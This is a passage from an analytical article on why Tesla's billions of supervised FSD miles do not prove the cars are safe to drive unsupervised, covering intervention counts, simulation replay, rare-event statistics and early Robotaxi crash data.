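Tesla's system still required supervision after reaching 10 billion miles. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reported in May that Musk had moved unsupervised driving in customers' cars to the end of 2026 at the earliest. In October, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a later date, the second quarter of 2027. Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026) explains that even then, owners would first add their cars to Tesla's own Robotaxi fleet. The cars would drive unsupervised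 only where that service already runs, in parts of six American metropolitan areas.

### Training data and proof

The two thresholds differ in purpose as well as size. In 2016 Tesla was estimating how much evidence regulators would want, whereas in 2026 Musk was estimating how much data the software needs to learn from.

A person can drive training miles by hand, and their value depends on what happens in them. In Europe, Tesla used trained drivers to produce examples of good driving over almost 2 million manually driven miles. It kept these separate from the roughly 1 million miles on which it tested FSD. To prove that a system is safe, the version that will go on sale has to do the driving, and someone has to count what goes wrong.

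Miles used to train a system should not also be used to validate it, just as replay tests of an emergency brake need recordings that its engineers have not used. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) lists training a system on its validation data as a known bad practice.

Ten billion miles is close to the 11 billion that RAND calculated for showing a 20% lower death rate, but RAND was counting miles that cars drive themselves. There is also no general rule that self-driving takes 10 billion miles of data. Waymo reports 82% fewer airbag deployments than human drivers over 127 million driverless miles, according to Electrek. Waymo's cars work in a limited number of cities and carry different sensors from Tesla's, so Tesla may well need more data than Waymo did, but how much more is an empirical question that can't be settled by a mileage total.

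### What the driver hides

Call an error dangerous if it would end in a crash unless the driver corrected it. The crash rate under supervision is then

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share that the driver fails to correct.

Very different systems can have the same crash rate:

| Dangerous errors | Share the driver corrects | Crashes with a driver | Crashes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
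| One per 10,000 miles | 99.9% | One per 10 million miles | One per 10,000 miles |
| One per 100,000 miles | 99% | One per 10 million miles | One per 100,000 miles |
| One per million miles | 90% | One per 10 million miles | One per million miles |

With more supervised miles, we could estimate the third column more precisely, but we still could not tell which row a system belongs in. Without a driver, the first system is a hundred times more dangerous than the last one.

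Tesla's own figures imply that FSD is ready to drive without supervision only if its supervisors are catching fairly few of its dangerous errors. Tesla's customers have one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, and one per 2.2 million when they drive similar cars by hand. If system errors caused all the collisions with FSD, the system alone would match the manual drivers only if supervisors currently corrected no more than 58% of its dangerous errors (1 − 2.2/5.3). If other road users caused half of the collisions and no Tesla driver could have prevented those, the limit rises to 74%. A supervisor who catches nine dangerous errors in ten is doing a good job, but at that share the unsupervised car would crash more often than the manual drivers under either assumption.

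In its evidence file for Europe, Tesla similarly attributes the low collision rates to a combination of factors, including the driver's ability to take over and the camera that keeps the driver attentive. It says that judging FSD only by how well it carries out manoeuvres would be "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design". That is a reasonable defence of a level 2 system, but it means the same collision rates can't be used as evidence that a car is safe with nobody watching.

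### Counting interventions

The crash count leaves out the errors that drivers corrected. In 10 million miles, the first system in the table has 999 necessary interventions and one crash, while the second has 99 necessary interventions and one crash. Adding necessary interventions to crashes gives the number of dangerous errors, which is 1,000 for the first system and 100 for the second.

Drivers also intervene because the car has chosen a slow lane, a passenger feels sick, or the situation looks doubtful. Suppose that a car does something doubtful once per 100 miles, and that one in 1,000 of these moments would end in a crash. A cautious driver who takes over every second time has 200 miles per intervention. A relaxed driver who takes over every fiftieth time has 5,000, although the car and its rate of dangerous errors are the same. A driver who is looking at a phone may have an even higher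 figure. Miles per intervention therefore rise both when the system improves and when people stop watching it.

Tesla writes that disengagements, in which drivers or the system switch FSD off, have become rarer while collision rates off the highway have fallen. The two trends together are better evidence than either alone, because collisions should have increased if disengagements had become rarer only because drivers were less watchful. However, Tesla's cited source for the disengagement rates is its study of driver distraction and fatigue, which reports how often drivers showed signs of tiredness but gives no disengagement rate.

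NHTSA's reporting order does not fill the gap because it covers crashes, not interventions. In California, a company whose system goes beyond level 2 has to give data to the state's motor vehicle department. Lambert reports that Tesla keeps a safety driver in every Robotaxi there to avoid this requirement.

*This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) describes an individual owner who went 20,000 miles without an intervention. By the zero-failure formula, this owner intervenes less than once per 6,700 miles on these routes and with this degree of patience. The streak is weak evidence about other owners, because the press reports the longest streaks. If a million owners each drove 20,000 miles and intervened once per 2,000 miles on average, about 45 of them would have no interventions by chance.

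Easy roads also distort the figure. Suppose that a system needs help once per 10,000 miles on highways and once per 500 miles elsewhere. If 63% of its miles were on highways, as with FSD, it would average about 1,250 miles per necessary intervention. At 46%, the share in manual driving, the average would be about 890, and at 95% it would be about 5,100. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) makes the same objection to disengagement counts, since a car tested in light traffic can go many miles without a disengagement and still be unsafe in heavy traffic.

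The three researchers, who worked at the camera supplier Mobileye, have a second objection. Disengagements are attractive as evidence because they are more frequent than accidents, but using them to judge safety assumes a stable relation between "almost an accident" and an accident. The researchers expect this relation to fail in the rare, difficult cases. For example, a fatal crash may be the first sign that a car cannot detect an overturned lorry, even if drivers have already intervened hundreds of times because it hesitated at junctions, where nobody was hurt. The American study of 100 cars gives the objection some support, since real crashes were 175 times as frequent as predicted from the near misses.

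### Replaying an intervention

A maker can try to identify which interventions were necessary by simulating what would have happened without them. Engineers load the recording into a simulator, remove the driver's action and let the software keep driving for a few seconds. If the simulated car hits something, the intervention counts as necessary.

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles with 10,000 interventions and two crashes, and 50 of the interventions end in collisions when replayed in simulation without the driver taking over. The estimate for unsupervised driving is then 52 crashes, or about one per 190,000 miles. But this estimate depends on how the simulator models other road users. If they brake in time in 40 of the 50 cases, 12 crashes remain, or about one per 830,000 miles. The recording doesn't show which estimate is right, because the driver took over before the others had to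 react.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a simulator accurate for one version of the driving software may be wrong for the next. The new version might occasionally confuse people around the car, and a simulator whose traffic model comes from older recordings would not reproduce that confusion. They conclude that checking the simulator is as hard as checking the car.

Replay also leaves out some of the help drivers give. A list of takeovers doesn't include a driver pressing the accelerator to end a hesitation, or leaving FSD off at a junction where it once went wrong.

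### What a large fleet can find

The best argument for supervised miles is that they include events too rare for a test fleet to meet reliably. Koopman and Wagner describe a hypothetical programme with 10 million miles of road testing and 100 million miles of recorded driving for simulation. A situation that arises once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the recordings. In 10 billion supervised miles, it would come up about 100 times.

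The size of Tesla's fleet also weakens the older objection that showing safety by driving would take too many miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated that a car would need 30 million miles to show that it is as safe as a human driver, and 30 billion to show that it is a thousand times safer, which they thought society would demand. They considered this infeasible, particularly since any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Tesla's customers drive 30 million miles in a day and 30 billion in less than three years.

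(Their distances are too short, however. They assumed one death per million hours at 30 miles per hour, about three times the American rate, and a distance equal to the average between two deaths. At 95% confidence and the actual rate, the first figure becomes RAND's 275 million miles, or ten days for Tesla's customers, and the second becomes 275 billion, or 26 years.)

A fleet can drive billions of supervised miles without encountering many rare dangers. Imagine 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation, each arising once per 10 billion miles, so that together they arise once per 10 million miles. After 10 billion miles, the fleet would not yet have encountered about 370 of them, and together those would arise once per 27 million miles. If a third of those encounters were fatal, they alone would cause more deaths per mile than American drivers do now. After 40 billion miles, only about 18 kinds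 would be left, arising once per 550 million miles. More distance therefore helps if the cars record the right moments and the software learns from them, but the mileage total doesn't show whether the software has learned.

A fleet can also run the software in the background while a person drives and record the cases where the software would have acted differently. This comparison covers every manual mile, so it doesn't depend on when drivers choose to switch the system on. It also adds no risk, because the software doesn't control the car.

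Silent comparison is better at finding benefits than harms. Tesla counted 12,668 major collisions in 25 billion miles of manual driving with active safety features over ten months of 2025. Engineers could look at each one and ask whether the software would have braked earlier. The crashes that the software would have caused are much harder to find, because they are hidden in the miles where nothing happened. If software and driver disagreed noticeably once per 1,000 miles, there would be 25 million disagreements to judge. To match the manual crash rate, no more than one in 2,000 of them could be a dangerous error, so a small bias in the judging could reverse the result. When the software would have turned left and the driver went straight, the recording stops being useful, as in replay, because the car never reached the place where the software would have taken it.

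### Releasing a car without proof

Koopman and Wagner propose to resolve the approval trap by accepting that a maker will have to decide before the evidence is complete. Tests, simulations and supervised driving provide what they call leading metrics, which predict safety. Only lagging metrics, such as crashes of driverless cars in actual use, can confirm it.

They object to relying on a test record alone for reasons beyond the number of miles. Even if the road testing in their hypothetical programme ended without an incident, the maker would know only that the car is safe as far as the tests have shown. Many kinds of event, each too rare to appear in the tests, can together happen often enough to exceed the allowed rate. The software may also change during the test, and the miles may be easy ones.

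They therefore propose four conditions for release:

- The maker has tested, simulated and analysed the car as far as is practicable, and has good reason to expect it to be safe enough.
- It has followed established engineering standards, including for the parts that involve no machine learning.
- It monitors the cars in use and responds to every incident, including near misses, without waiting for deaths to accumulate.
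- It has a safety culture in which nobody lowers the standard at release on the grounds that a later update will fix the problem.

The fourth condition is the weak point, since outsiders can hardly measure a company's culture. Koopman and Wagner, who wrote the paper at Edge Case Research, a company specialising in the safety of such systems, also leave open how much uncertainty is too much. But their distinction between leading and lagging metrics helps classify supervised miles. Crashes per supervised mile are a lagging metric for a level 2 system, because they measure the product as sold, but only a leading metric for the same software without a driver.

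Their approach also allows pilot projects, which work much like the limited sales that Wachenfeld proposed. Tesla's Robotaxi service looks like such a project. Tesla began removing the safety monitors from the cars in January 2026, and by the end of September those cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without a monitor, according to Motorhead.

### The first driverless miles

Tesla's early reports on this pilot rely on the word "notable", which is no clearer than RDW's "relevant" in the Dutch approval. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported that in July Elluswamy cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Motorhead's count of the crash reports to NHTSA shows three driverless Robotaxi crashes a month from May to July, so at least six had happened by July. They may all have been minor, or other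 drivers' fault.

Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes by the end of September, or about one per 80,000 miles. With a monitor on board, the same taxis had 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to February, or one per 57,000 miles. The 5.3 million miles per major collision for supervised FSD is not comparable, because the NHTSA reports include light contacts. Removing the monitor has not visibly made the rate worse, although the counts are small and the software has probably improved since then.

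Crashes per mile probably fell in August and September, perhaps by half, although the newsletter emphasises that crashes surged. There were 15 in those two months, against nine from May to July, but miles grew faster. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the fleet had driven about 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and more than a million by 3 September.

Even these miles include some human help. In three of the crashes since January, a remote operator was driving the car. In most of the five such crashes since the service began, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took control. A fair count of the system's failures would include every remote takeover, not only those that ended in a crash.

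Driverless miles are few, but each is much stronger evidence about driving without supervision than a supervised mile. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have 0.76 major collisions per million miles on urban collector roads, which are probably the closest match to the Robotaxi's slow city routes. To show with 95% confidence that Robotaxis have a lower rate, Tesla would need 3.9 million unsupervised miles without a major collision, or 8.3 million with two. That result would apply only to airbag crashes in the Robotaxi's service zones, not to deaths or to customers' cars on other roads.

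On 2 December Tesla announced that its Robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether this includes miles with a supervisor on board. If none of the miles were supervised, and the cars had at most two major collisions, Tesla would have its proof for those zones. If most were supervised, the collision count again leaves out the crashes that the supervisors prevented.
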